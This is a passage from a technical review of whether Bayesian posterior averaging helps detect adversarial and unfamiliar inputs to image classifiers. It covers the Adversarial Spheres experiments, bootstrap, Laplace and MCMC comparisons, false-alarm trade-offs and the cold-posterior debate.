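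Smith and Gal point out that attacks tend to lower the entropy of the prediction as a side effect of raising the probability of one class. This also lowers the upper bound on mutual information, which can't exceed that entropy.

The bound also limits what mutual information can add to a plain entropy detector. Any input whose mutual information exceeds a given threshold also has a predictive entropy above it, so at equal thresholds a mutual information detector never catches an attack that an entropy detector misses. It can, however, avoid flagging ambiguous ordinary inputs, which may allow its operator to set a lower threshold.

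If the averaged prediction is confidently wrong, nearly all the posterior weight must be on models that also reject the right class. Suppose the average gives the wrong class a probability of 0.99, and therefore the right class at most 0.01. If more than 2% of the posterior weight were on models that gave the right class at least 0.5, those models alone would raise the average for that class above 0.01. So at least 98% of the weight is on models that give the right class less than 0.5. An attacker can therefore cause a confident error only if plausible models share an error and the attacker can find it.

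The most direct evidence comes from Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They attacked a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested the altered images on four others that differed from it only in their random starting point. Their score measures how far the alteration moves the average prediction of those four networks, as a fraction of the usual distance between their predictions for ordinary images of the two classes. A score near 0 means that the average prediction barely changes and the error is specific to the attacked network, a case they call an adversarial bug. A score of 1 means that the average prediction changes as much as it usually would between ordinary images of the two classes.

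| Largest change per pixel | Accuracy of the attacked network | Successful attacks with a score below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

With the smallest changes, most successful attacks were bugs, which a detector that compares models should catch. At 8/255, which still looks like a small change, the bugs had almost disappeared.

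Training on the altered images supports the distinction. Crawford and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues with attacks designed not to affect the other networks. Test accuracy dropped from 62.0% to 11.3%, roughly the level of guessing. Bugs contain almost nothing that predicts the label, which would explain why they don't affect other models.

They also tried sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights where the loss stays low when the weights change slightly. At 1/255 it cut the share of bugs from 64.3% to 27.8%, but it didn't increase the size of the change needed to alter the shared patterns. The method isn't Bayesian, but it too takes neighbouring weights into account, so averaging over a single peak of the posterior might similarly remove the private errors while leaving the common ones.

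These figures don't give the share of attacks that a Bayesian detector would miss. A score above 0.10 can also mean that the four networks disagreed, which a detector would flag. But the attack targeted only one network, and an attacker with access to all four could look for shared errors from the start.

Four networks that differ only in their starting point are also a narrow sample of the posterior. A fuller sample might include models that fit the training labels without relying on the brittle patterns. But even if these models gave the wrong class zero probability, they would need to hold more than a tenth of the posterior to bring the averaged confidence in that class below 0.9 when all the other models are certain of it.

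## A controlled test on two concentric spheres

It is hard to check on photographs whether plausible models share an error, because nobody can write down the set of valid images or the correct class boundary. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), another version of their paper on high-dimensional geometry, describes a task in which both have simple formulas. Bekasov and Murray used that task to compare a carefully sampled posterior with several substitutes that take less computation.

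### Errors that random testing misses

Each input is a point in 500-dimensional space. Points of class 0 lie on a sphere of radius 1, and points of class 1 lie on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. To draw a point, one samples 500 independent Gaussian numbers and rescales the resulting vector to length 1 or 1.3. A point's distance from the centre alone determines its label, so there is no label noise and no aleatoric uncertainty. Any sphere with the same centre and a radius between 1 and 1.3 separates the classes perfectly.

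To look for errors, Gilmer and colleagues start from a point *x* on one of the spheres and raise the probability of the wrong class, $\hat{y}$, without changing the point's length:

$$\max_{\hat{x}} P(\hat{y} \mid \hat{x}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\hat{x}\|_2 = \|x\|_2$$

After every gradient step, the search rescales the point back onto its sphere, so the true class never changes. The data are uniform on each sphere, so the new point is also exactly as probable as the old one, and a detector that looks for improbable inputs has no basis for flagging it. This search found errors in an otherwise accurate ReLU network trained on 50 million points. With fewer than about 60 dimensions, it found no errors.

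A simpler network shows how such errors coexist with near-perfect accuracy. It squares its hidden units, and its decision boundary is an ellipsoid:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1$$

Here *z* is the input after a rotation, and the coefficients $\alpha_i$ depend on the learned weights. The network assigns a point to the inner sphere if the sum is below 1. A point on the inner sphere that lies on axis *i* has $z_i^2 = 1$ and zeros elsewhere, so its sum is $\alpha_i$, which must not exceed 1. The matching point on the outer sphere has a sum of $1.69\,\alpha_i$, which must be at least 1. The network is free of errors only if all 500 coefficients lie between 0.592 and 1.

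When every training step used fresh data, all 500 coefficients ended up in that range. With a fixed training set, 394 of them were wrong, yet the network made no errors on 20 million random points, and Gilmer and colleagues estimate its error rate at about 10⁻¹¹. (Versions of the paper differ here. One gives 325 wrong coefficients and a rate of about 10⁻²⁰ in its text, but 394 and 10⁻¹¹ in a figure caption. The figures quoted here are 394 and 10⁻¹¹.)

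Suppose that half of the coefficients are 0.30 and the other half 1.29, so that every one is wrong. The network misclassifies a point on the inner sphere only if more than about 71% of the point's squared length falls on the axes with the large coefficient. For a random point, that share is close to 50%, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. An error requires a share more than six standard deviations above the mean, which happens less than once in ten billion draws. But an attacker can cause one by shifting the point's length onto those axes. By similar reasoning, Gilmer and colleagues estimate that in 2,000 dimensions a classifier could ignore 62% of the coordinates and still err on only one point in 10¹⁴.

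Training does not push the coefficients back into range either. Gilmer and colleagues started training with all 500 coefficients correct. The average loss on test points fell, but within 1,000 steps the search found errors again, because the training loss depends mostly on accuracy at typical points and very little on the rare ones.

Many combinations of coefficients therefore fit a fixed training set almost equally well, and these combinations are wrong along different axes. Posterior averaging ought to help in this situation. The adversarial points are valid inputs, the hardest kind for a detector, but here the training data do not determine their labels.

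### Bekasov and Murray's experiment

Bekasov and Murray replaced the network with a model small enough to sample from properly. It is logistic regression, as in the two-feature example, applied to squared coordinates:

$$P(y=1 \mid x, w) = \sigma\!\left(\sum_{i=1}^{500} w_i x_i^2\right)$$

Its decision boundary is again an ellipsoid, now aligned with the coordinate axes. The correct boundary has 500 equal weights, up to a rescaling of the features. The training set had 1,000 points and the validation set had 100,000. Each weight had an independent Gaussian prior with mean 0 and a width of 100. The prior is this wide because the labels contain no noise, so a model should be confident about them, and that requires large weights.

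Every method that averages did so over 1,000 models. Bekasov and Murray report three quantities:

- **Validation confidence** is the mean, over the validation points, of the probability that the averaged prediction gives to the true class, $\mathbb{E}_{x}[\,p(y_{\text{true}} \mid x)\,]$.
- **Adversarial error** is the highest probability for the wrong class that the search found anywhere on the spheres, $\max_x p(1 - y_{\text{true}} \mid x)$.
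- **Resampled error** is the probability that a second ensemble, built in the same way, gives to the wrong class on the adversarial points found for the original ensemble.

An adversarial error near 1 means the model is confidently wrong, one near 0.5 means it is unsure, and one below 0.5 means the search found no misclassified point. Pushing the error further above 0.5 also lowers the predictive entropy, so the search is also an attack on entropy detectors. The search gives only a lower bound on the worst error, because a better search might find a worse point.

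Bekasov and Murray had to make sure that their search did not stall. When a model is extremely confident, σ is so flat that its computed gradient is exactly zero, and an attack that stands still can make a classifier look robust. For a single model they maximised the logit instead of the probability. That doesn't work for an ensemble, where one model with an enormous logit would dominate the average. They used a lower bound for the first 300 steps:

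$$\log \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma(a_m) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log \sigma(a_m)$$

where $a_m$ is the logit of the *m*-th model for the wrong class. The right-hand side keeps a usable gradient when the left-hand side is flat. After that they switched to the real objective.

| Method | Validation confidence | Adversarial error | Resampled error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP (one model) | 1.000 | 0.999 | – |
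| Laplace approximation | 0.501 | 0.499 | – |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.957 |
| MCMC | 0.976 | 0.558 | 0.205 |
| Variational inference | 0.991 | 0.606 | 0.516 |
| Hierarchical variational inference | 0.978 | 0.678 | 0.561 |
| MCMC, shared-mean prior | 1.000 | 0.341 | 0.301 |

### One model against the sampled posterior

Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights produces a single model, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) model. It classified every validation point correctly and with full confidence, but it assigned a probability of 0.999 to the wrong class for at least one other point on the spheres. So even a nearly linear model can have adversarial inputs in this task, though they disappeared with a large training set.

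Bekasov and Murray found that a stronger penalty did not help, even though the model had 500 weights and only 1,000 examples. They point out that the penalty discourages large weights, which the true solution has. Bekasov (2022) repeats and extends the experiment in a doctoral thesis, *Accurate and reliable probabilistic modeling with high-dimensional data*, and adds that many sensible penalties give a validation loss too small for the computer to distinguish from zero. The validation data therefore cannot be used to choose between these penalties.

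MCMC (Markov chain Monte Carlo) is the family of samplers that includes HMC and the slice sampling used here. Under the same prior as MAP, it reduced the adversarial error from 0.999 to 0.558. At that value the predictive entropy is 0.686 nats, against a maximum of 0.693, so the most confident mistake the search could find was still close to an even split. Average validation confidence also fell, from 1.000 to 0.976. Bekasov and Murray regard this loss as reasonable, because some validation points are not close to any of the 1,000 training points. However, the average doesn't show whether the model is slightly uncertain about every validation point or very uncertain about a few, and a detector would raise quite different numbers of false alarms in the two cases.

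A newly drawn set of 1,000 models gave the wrong class a probability of only 0.205 on the points found for the first set, so the attack had partly exploited chance features of the first set. This is easy to do in 500 dimensions. Suppose the posterior were a standard Gaussian, with no preferred direction. The average of 1,000 independent draws would still not be exactly zero. An attacker could find the direction of that average, along which about 76% of the draws would fall on the same side of zero, even though the true posterior is split evenly. With 10,000 draws, the majority shrinks to about 59%.

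The 2018 paper gives no error bars, so the thesis is the best available check on how stable its results are. In the thesis, Bekasov used HMC instead of slice sampling, a prior width of 10 instead of 100, and a million validation points.

| Method | Validation confidence, 2018 / 2022 | Adversarial error, 2018 / 2022 | Resampled error, 2018 / 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.999 / 0.964 | – |
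| Bootstrap | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.961 / 0.869 | 0.957 / 0.863 |
| Variational | 0.991 / 0.984 | 0.606 / 0.632 | 0.516 / – |
| MCMC | 0.976 / 0.976 | 0.558 / 0.612 | 0.205 / 0.504 |

The two runs agree on the ranking and on MCMC's validation confidence, but not on the resampled error. One would expect an error of 0.504 if the data gave no information about these points, whereas 0.205 would mean that the posterior mostly got them right. On these points, the runs agree only that a fresh set of samples makes no confident mistake, and the low figure from 2018 probably shouldn't carry much weight.

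The thesis also reports the mean log probability of the true class over all adversarial points, not just the worst. It was −1.83 for MAP, −1.34 for the bootstrap and −0.74 for MCMC. An even split between the two classes would give −0.69, so the MCMC prediction was typically uncertain on these points too.

### Why bootstrap models share their errors

Some textbooks say that a bootstrap ensemble approximates the posterior by training each member on a resampled copy of the data. Here its adversarial error was 0.961, barely better than a single model. A second ensemble had an error of 0.957 on the same points, so an attacker needs to know only the method and the training set, not the particular models.

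Bekasov traced the cause by moving the weights along the directions that correspond to adversarial points and measuring the training loss. The loss changed a lot along the directions of ordinary validation points and was lowest on the correct side. It hardly changed along adversarial directions, so the data barely constrained the weights there, but its minimum was slightly on the wrong side. Resampling the training points did not move this minimum.

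Each bootstrap model settles at the minimum of its own loss. Suppose the best-fitting value along some direction is −0.1, where negative values give the wrong answer, and values within about 1 of it fit almost as well. Resampling might shift the best value by 0.01, so all the bootstrap models would stay negative and make the same error. If we instead sampled from a Gaussian posterior with a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, 54% of the samples would be negative, and the averaged prediction would be close to an even split.

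In Bekasov's measurements, the weights of the MCMC models spread over tens of units along the adversarial directions, while those of the bootstrap models stayed within about a tenth of a unit. The bootstrap measures how much the best fit depends on the particular training points, but detection requires knowing how many other fits would have done nearly as well.

A deep ensemble would not have fixed the method here, because the posterior of logistic regression with a Gaussian prior has only one peak, so every starting point would lead to the same model. When a neural network's posterior has many separate peaks, ensembles have another source of disagreement, so this result provides little evidence about them.

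### Why the Laplace approximation is uncertain everywhere

The Laplace row has a lower adversarial error than MCMC, but this doesn't show that the model detects adversarial inputs, because its validation confidence is only 0.501. The model is split almost evenly between the two classes on practically every input, so no threshold could separate adversarial inputs from ordinary ones.

This happens because of the shape of the posterior. If a set of weights (including the constant term) separates the training data, so does every positive multiple of it. Once the weights are large enough to give all 1,000 labels a probability of almost 1, scaling them up further barely changes the likelihood. The likelihood is therefore nearly flat around the posterior's peak, and almost all the curvature there comes from the prior. The Laplace approximation sets its width from that curvature, so its Gaussian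 is about as wide as the prior.

The true posterior is much narrower than the approximation in most directions. It ends abruptly where the weights start to misclassify training points, but these cut-offs are some distance from the peak, and the curvature at the peak does not reflect them. Many models drawn from the approximation therefore misclassify some of the training data.

MacKay's formula gives an idea of the effect. With 500 features rescaled to unit variance and a standard deviation of 100 for each weight, the logit at a typical point has a standard deviation of about 2,200. The formula then divides the mean logit by about 1,400, which lowers the confidence for a mean logit of 10 from 0.99995 to 0.502.

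A Gaussian centred on the MAP weights has the same decision boundary as the MAP model, so the points that fooled MAP must still get slightly more than 0.5 for the wrong class. Read literally, the figure of 0.499 means that the search found no misclassified points, probably because it stopped early on an almost flat surface.

### Why a poor fit to the posterior can still score well

Variational inference here fitted a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix, which allows for correlations between the weights. Its predictions were close to those of MCMC, with slightly higher validation confidence (0.991) and adversarial error (0.606). Bekasov and Murray call this similarity surprising because the fit was visibly wrong. The Gaussian gave almost no probability to large weights, so it ruled out the steepest decision boundaries, which are the closest to the truth.

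Bekasov's explanation is that the Gaussian covered the directions of the weight vectors well and missed mainly their lengths. Without a constant term, the direction alone determines which class a model predicts at a given point, and the length affects only how confident the prediction is. If half of the models have a logit of 4 at an adversarial point and the other half have −4, doubling every weight changes the logits to 8 and −8 but leaves the average prediction at 0.5. When nearly all the models are confident, the averaged probability is essentially the share of models that predict each class, so the lengths of the weight vectors hardly matter.

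So a good score in this test is weak evidence that a method has found the right posterior. The reverse holds as well. Bekasov and Murray tried to improve the fit by describing direction and length separately:

$$w_i = e^{v/2} z_i, \qquad z_i \sim N(0, 1), \qquad v \sim N(0, \sigma_v^2)$$

With one Gaussian for *z* and another for *v*, the fitted distribution no longer excluded large weights and looked more like the posterior. The adversarial error nevertheless rose to 0.678, and the validation confidence fell to 0.978. The paper gives no reason for this. It may be partly because the new parametrisation also changes the prior, so the method approximates a different posterior. Without error bars, a gap of 0.07 also may not mean much.

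### A prior that expects similar weights

The last row uses MCMC again and changes only the prior. All the weights now come from a Gaussian around a common mean, and the model has to infer that mean as well:

$$w_i \sim N(\mu, \sigma_w^2), \qquad \mu \sim N(0, \sigma_\mu^2)$$

Validation confidence returned to 1.000, and the adversarial error dropped to 0.341. Because this error is below 0.5, the search found no point that the averaged prediction misclassifies. At the worst point it found, the model gave the right answer with a confidence of about 0.66.

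Splitting the logit of a point of length *r* into two parts shows why the cost on ordinary points disappeared. With *b* for the constant term,

$$b + \sum_i w_i x_i^2 \;=\; b + \mu r^2 \;+\; \sum_i (w_i - \mu)\, x_i^2$$

The part with μ depends only on the point's length, which is the same for every point in a class. All 1,000 training examples provide evidence about this part, and that evidence applies everywhere on the spheres. The remaining sum depends on where the point lies, and the data must determine it separately for each axis.

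Under the independent prior, the position-dependent part dominates. The thesis uses 500 independent weights, each with standard deviation 10, so their average has a standard deviation of only 0.45, and weight vectors with a large common part are extremely rare. Adding a shared mean with standard deviation 10 raises the typical common part from 0.45 to 10 and leaves the deviations as wide as before. Nearly equal weights then have enough prior probability for the posterior to favor them given the data.

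A numerical example shows the effect of the ratio between the two parts. Let the common weight be 10, with the boundary halfway between the squared radii of 1 and 1.69. A typical point on the inner sphere then has a logit of −3.45, so the wrong class has a probability of 0.03. If the deviations have a standard deviation of 1, they change the logit of a random point by only about 0.06. An attacker who puts the point's whole length on the worst axis raises the logit by about 3, which gives the wrong class a probability of about 0.39. If the deviations are five times as large, random points are still classified correctly, because their logits change by only about 0.3, but the same attack raises the logit by about 15 and the model makes a confident mistake.

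Bekasov varied the width of the deviations and left the squared features unscaled, so that equal weights would be exactly right.

| Prior | Validation confidence | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent weights | 0.892 | 0.635 |
| Shared mean, deviations of width 10 | 0.998 | 0.363 |
| Shared mean, deviations of width 1 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

The narrow version's prior nearly specifies the solution in advance, as Bekasov admits. The middle row is more interesting because its prior allows large differences between the weights and still removes almost all of the drop in performance on ordinary data. The top row, which uses the ordinary prior, is a reason for caution about the main experiment. Bekasov attributes its weaker results to the unscaled features. Scaling alone made the difference between a validation confidence of 0.976 and one of 0.892.

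The shared mean is a soft form of the invariance that Gal and Smith's theorem requires, since equal weights make the prediction independent of a point's direction. Bekasov and Murray knew the answer and acknowledge that their knowledge of the problem guided their choice of this prior, though the data also favour it once it is proposed. The squared coordinates are also a large hint, because they turn a curved boundary into a linear one. Structure of this kind can help even without a posterior. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that its features would give a near-perfect classifier on the spheres from a modest amount of data, even under attack. Nobody knows which prior would play the same role for photographs.

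### The same test with learned features

Bekasov also ran the test without the hint. A neural network with four hidden layers learned its own features from 100 million points on the spheres, and Bekasov then replaced its final layer with Bayesian logistic regression. Applying Bayesian inference only to the last layer is a common way to reduce computation.

The benefit disappeared. MAP, variational inference and MCMC all had a validation confidence of 1.000 and an adversarial error of 1.000. The mean log probability of the true class on adversarial points was −89 under MCMC, lower than the −31 under MAP.

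Bekasov plotted one of the learned features and found that it separated the two classes cleanly on validation points, but that its values were reversed on adversarial points. As with feature 1 in the two-feature example, the data determine the weight on such a feature very well, so all the sampled models switch to the wrong class together. Uncertainty about the earlier layers would have exposed the attack, but ordinary training had already fixed those layers at a single setting.

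## What the uncertainty costs on ordinary validation points

On the spheres, sampling the posterior lowered the average validation confidence from 1.000 to 0.976. This drop combines effects that whoever runs the classifier would want to know separately: averaging can change how often the classifier is right on ordinary inputs, make it less confident when it is right, and push more ordinary inputs past the detector's threshold. Accuracy often improves while confidence falls, and the number of false alarms doesn't depend on either alone.

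### What an average confidence leaves open

Suppose a two-class detector flags every input whose most probable class gets less than 0.9. A mean confidence of 0.976 in the true class is compatible with very different results:

| Confidence in the true class | Ordinary inputs flagged | Ordinary inputs misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.976 on every point | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 on 4.8% of points, 1 on the rest | 4.8% | depends on how ties break |
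| Just under 0.9 on 24% of points, 1 on the rest | 24% | 0% |
| 0 on 2.4% of points, 1 on the rest | 0% | 2.4% |

Bekasov and Murray report only the mean confidence of their MCMC model, which is 0.024 below full confidence. The detector flags a point only if its confidence is more than 0.1 below full confidence, so the false-alarm rate at this threshold could be anywhere between zero and 24%. In the bottom row, the classifier is certain and wrong on some points, so the detector cannot flag them.

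### Overlapping scores

Low confidence does no harm by itself, because the detector's threshold can be lowered to match. Halving the logit of every averaged prediction in a two-class classifier turns a confidence of 0.99 into 0.91 and one of 0.90 into 0.75. If the detector's threshold is lowered from 0.90 to 0.75, it flags the same inputs as before. The same holds for any strictly increasing rescaling of the score, so the ROC curve doesn't change.

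The main problem is that ordinary inputs can look as uncertain as adversarial ones. The worst adversarial point on the spheres had a confidence of 0.558 under MCMC. A threshold of 0.9 would separate it from the validation points if they all had a confidence of 0.976. But if 4.8% of them had a confidence of 0.5, any threshold that caught the attack would flag those points too.

The rescaling argument reaches a practical limit with the Laplace approximation on the spheres. When nearly every sampled model outputs either 0 or 1, the average of 1,000 models has a sampling error of up to 0.016. That is much larger than the difference between confidences of 0.501 and 0.499, so moving the threshold wouldn't help.

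It also applies only to the final score. Changing the posterior changes which models enter the average, and that can reorder the inputs.

### When attacks are rare

If attacks are rare, even a small overlap makes most alarms false. Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack and the detector catches 90% of attacks. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, 10,000 inputs produce on average about 500 false alarms and 0.9 real ones, so about one alarm in 556 is real.

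| False-alarm rate | Alarms per 10,000 inputs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 501 | 1 in 556 |
| 1% | 101 | 1 in 112 |
| 0.1% | 11 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | 1.9 | 1 in 2.1 |

Catching every attack instead of 90% of them would improve the top row only to 1 correct alarm in 501. Under these assumptions, nearly all the benefit comes from reducing false alarms. If attacks made up one input in 100, the same detector would be right about once in 6.5 alarms, so the acceptable false-alarm rate depends on how often people attack the system.

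Reported false-alarm rates can be far above 5%. Raina and Schmah measured them for the task of detecting unfamiliar images, not adversarial ones, using the Bayesian network they had trained on 5,000 MNIST digits. With the threshold set low enough to catch 95% of pictures of clothing, predictive entropy flagged 21.4% of the ordinary digits, against 71.0% for the entropy of an ordinary network. The Bayesian network was 97.9% accurate and the ordinary one 97.0%, so accuracy barely reflects the gap in false alarms. Since the Bayesian network got only about 2% of the digits wrong, it must have classified at least nine in ten of those it flagged correctly.

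More training data didn't always reduce false alarms. Increasing the training set from 500 digits to 1,000 raised the Bayesian network's accuracy from 92.6% to 95.2%, but also raised its false-alarm rate from 51.0% to 58.5%.

The false-alarm rate also depends on the choice of score. Raina and Schmah also averaged the sampled networks' logits instead of their probabilities, and used the largest averaged logit as the score. With the same 5,000 digits, this cut the false-alarm rate on the clothing test from 21.4% to 7.7%. So some of the overlap came from how the score summarised the models, not from the posterior.

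### Higher accuracy with lower confidence

In the HMC study by Izmailov and colleagues, accuracy and confidence moved in opposite directions on photographs. They trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images. They ran HMC three times independently, discarded the first 50 samples of each run, or chain, and kept 240 networks from each. This took as much computation as tens of millions of ordinary passes through the training data. The table gives each method's mean accuracy over three independent runs (for HMC, one chain each) on clean test images and on the same images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five intensities.

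| Method | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| One ordinarily trained network | 83.4% | 71.0% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| Variational inference, separate Gaussian per weight | 86.5% | 75.4% |

On clean images, HMC's accuracy was about six percentage points higher than the single network's, but its predictions were less confident. The single network was much too confident, so some reduction was an improvement, but HMC's confidence fell below its accuracy. Deep ensembles and variational inference had the closest match between confidence and accuracy.

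Izmailov and colleagues also plotted what individual HMC samples predicted for eight test images. For some images, every sample gave the right class a probability near 1, but for others the probability varied between nearly 1 and nearly 0 from one sample to the next. The averaged prediction can still be right for these images, but their mutual information is high, so a detector would probably flag them. Eight images are too few to estimate how common this is.

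The additional uncertainty helped only a little with detecting unfamiliar images. Izmailov and colleagues used the top class's averaged confidence to detect images from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes. HMC had an AUC of 0.857 and the deep ensemble 0.853. On photographs of house numbers, HMC had an AUC of 0.881 and the ensemble 0.853, while a specialised detector based on distances between a network's internal features scored 0.991.

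### Cold posteriors

One might suspect that a posterior which is too cautious on ordinary images is simply the wrong posterior. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, gave this suspicion its best-known form. They sharpened the posterior with a temperature *T* below 1:

$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \big(p(D \mid w)\, p(w)\big)^{1/T}$$

A temperature of 1 gives the ordinary posterior. A temperature of 0.1 amounts to counting every training label ten times and narrowing the prior. As *T* approaches zero, only the parameter settings with the highest posterior density keep any weight.

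Wenzel and colleagues used a stochastic-gradient method to sample 27 ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and averaged their predictions. At a temperature of 1, the average did worse than a single ordinarily trained network. Below about 0.1, it became markedly more accurate and gave the right labels much higher probability. The gain persisted down to 0.0001, where the average beat the single network. A network that classified film reviews as positive or negative did best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2. Practitioners had been using such temperatures for years, in some cases because of a programming mistake.

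If Bayes' rule is optimal for a correct model, counting the data ten times should make predictions worse. Wenzel and colleagues first checked their sampling for faults. On small networks with synthetic data, their sampler agreed with HMC, and both did best at a temperature of 1. Changing the number of images per training step from 32 to 256 did not remove the effect on CIFAR-10, and their analysis indicated that averaging more networks wouldn't either.

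They then suspected the prior. A typical network drawn from it assigned most training images to the same few classes, which is a strange assumption to make before seeing any labels. However, the effect persisted at every prior width they tried.

#### Randomly altered training images

Izmailov and colleagues traced most of the effect to data augmentation, the common practice of training on randomly altered copies of each image. When they reran the code of Wenzel and colleagues, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raised accuracy from 87.5% to 91.1% with augmentation but reduced it from 86.9% to 85.2% without. Their HMC runs on film reviews, at temperatures between 0.03 and 10, also did best at 1.

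Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, worked out why augmentation has this effect. If the sampler picks one of *K* altered copies $t_j(x_i)$ at random each time it uses an image, it ends up sampling from

$$p(w) \prod_{i} \prod_{j=1}^{K} p\big(y_i \mid t_j(x_i), w\big)^{1/K}$$

Each copy counts as only 1/*K* of an observation. The enlarged dataset is therefore weaker evidence than the same number of separate images would be, and cooling compensates for this. A temperature of 1/*K* would count every copy in full, but this can overstate the evidence, because if all the copies were identical, the same label would be counted *K* times.

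#### Labels cleaner than the model assumes

Another explanation is that the model allows for more label noise than the data contain. Kapoor and colleagues show this with a simple calculation. Suppose that, before seeing an image's label, the model considers every possible set of class probabilities equally likely. After seeing one label, with *C* classes, its expected probability for that label is 2/(*C* + 1). With 100 classes, that is about 2%, *on a training image*. Raising the likelihood to the power 1/*T* has the same effect as seeing the label 1/*T* times:

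$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,p_y\,] = \frac{1 + 1/T}{C + 1/T}$$

At a temperature of 0.01, the expected confidence in the training label rises to 50.5%. A real network's prior doesn't treat all class probabilities as equally likely, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.

Kapoor and colleagues then changed the model instead of the temperature. Their version explicitly assumes that labels contain little noise, which favours networks that are confident in some class on every training image. On CIFAR-10 with augmentation, the standard model worked best at a temperature of 0.001, while the modified one gave near-optimal accuracy at a temperature of 1.

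Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, offers a reason for the clean labels: people select benchmark images. Suppose that *S* people label a photograph and it enters the dataset only if they all agree. The probability of the agreed label is then

$$p(y \mid x, w)^S$$

so each image that survives carries the evidence of *S* labels. This is the same as a likelihood at a temperature of 1/*S*. The match isn't exact in practice, because the people who build a dataset normally discard the ambiguous photographs, and those would also have carried information.

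Aitchison tested this on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, each labelled by about 50 people. Cooling greatly helped a network trained on one label per image, but the benefit almost vanished when the network trained on all the labels. Aitchison's point is that a Bayesian model ought to use every label it has, though the result may look trivial because using 50 labels makes the likelihood about 50 times stronger.

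A comparison with galaxy photographs avoids that objection. Aitchison selected 12,500 galaxies at random and another 12,500 on which volunteers agreed most, and used 2,500 from each set for training. Cooling changed the test error by a factor of about three on the high-agreement galaxies, but by only about 20% on the random ones. Aitchison also added random errors to CIFAR-10 labels, which removed the benefit of cooling and eventually reversed it.

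#### Where the dispute stands

The explanations can all be partly right. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reports that data selection, augmentation and the prior can each reproduce the effect on its own. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) treats selection as only a partial explanation.

The matter was still open in 2026. *Priors Matter* (2025) found that Bayesian networks learning to play simple video games performed better at lower temperatures. In this setting, the program starts with little data and relies on its uncertainty to explore. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) still treats the effect as a reason to question both the sampling methods and the priors in use.

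Some of a detector's uncertainty on ordinary images may therefore come from a modelling mistake. If the model assumes noisy labels but the labels are clean, correcting that assumption should restore confidence on familiar images. It wouldn't remove the uncertainty caused by too few examples, as on the spheres, where the labels contain no noise.

Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) show in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* that approximating the posterior can make predictions too uncertain even when the model is correct. They study linear regression with the correct prior and noise level, and approximate the posterior with a separate Gaussian for each weight. They prove that, averaged over the training inputs, the approximation's predictions are at least as uncertain as those of the exact posterior, and usually more uncertain. Researchers usually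 expect this approximation to be overconfident.

A model with two weights shows the effect. Suppose the two input features were always equal in training, so the data determine the sum of the weights well but do not constrain their difference. Let the exact posterior variance be 0.01 for an input of length 1 along the direction of the data and 1 for an input of the same length at right angles to it. The best approximation with independent weights has a variance of about 0.02 in *both* directions, which is twice the exact value for ordinary inputs and one-fiftieth of it for unfamiliar ones. A detector could use the 100-fold difference between the exact variances, but the approximation removes it.

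In this model, a temperature of about 0.5 gives the approximation the correct variance on ordinary inputs, but inputs orthogonal to the data would need a temperature of about 50. No single temperature suits both. Odgers and colleagues likewise conclude that cooling suits familiar data and warming suits unfamiliar data.

### Slightly damaged images

A validation set of clean photographs can also underestimate the loss on ordinary data. Real inputs may include dim, blurred or noisy pictures that nobody has tampered with, and averaging can reduce accuracy as well as confidence on these. HMC's six-point lead over a single network on clean images disappeared on corrupted ones, where HMC also did much worse than the deep ensemble.

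In their companion paper on shifted data, Izmailov and colleagues tested whether this loss comes from weights that keep their random values from the prior. They added noise to MNIST digits along different directions. Along the 50 directions in which the training images vary most, the HMC average and an ordinary network were about equally robust. Along the 50 in which they vary least, the noise hurt the HMC average but hardly affected the ordinary network.

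Small convolutional networks, which apply the same weights to every patch of the image, have the same problem when some weighted sum of a patch's pixels never varies in training. On brightened and foggy MNIST digits, HMC with one of the priors did no better than guessing, while a deep ensemble kept its accuracy above 90%. Rotating or shifting the digits reduced accuracy much less, because these changes mostly preserve the relations between pixels.

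These accuracies don't measure how many damaged images a detector would flag. If the sampled networks disagree on the damaged images, the detector would at least flag many of the errors. An operator who set the threshold on clean images would then see more alarms whenever the camera got dirty. Gal and Smith's HMC network became nearly as uncertain about noise as about an attack, which suggests this could happen.

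The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) re-examined the published HMC samples and found that the three chains differed by up to 8% in accuracy on some corruptions. One chain was consistently less robust than the other two. The chains agreed much more closely on clean images. So the samples may not represent the full posterior on unfamiliar inputs, where detection depends on it most.

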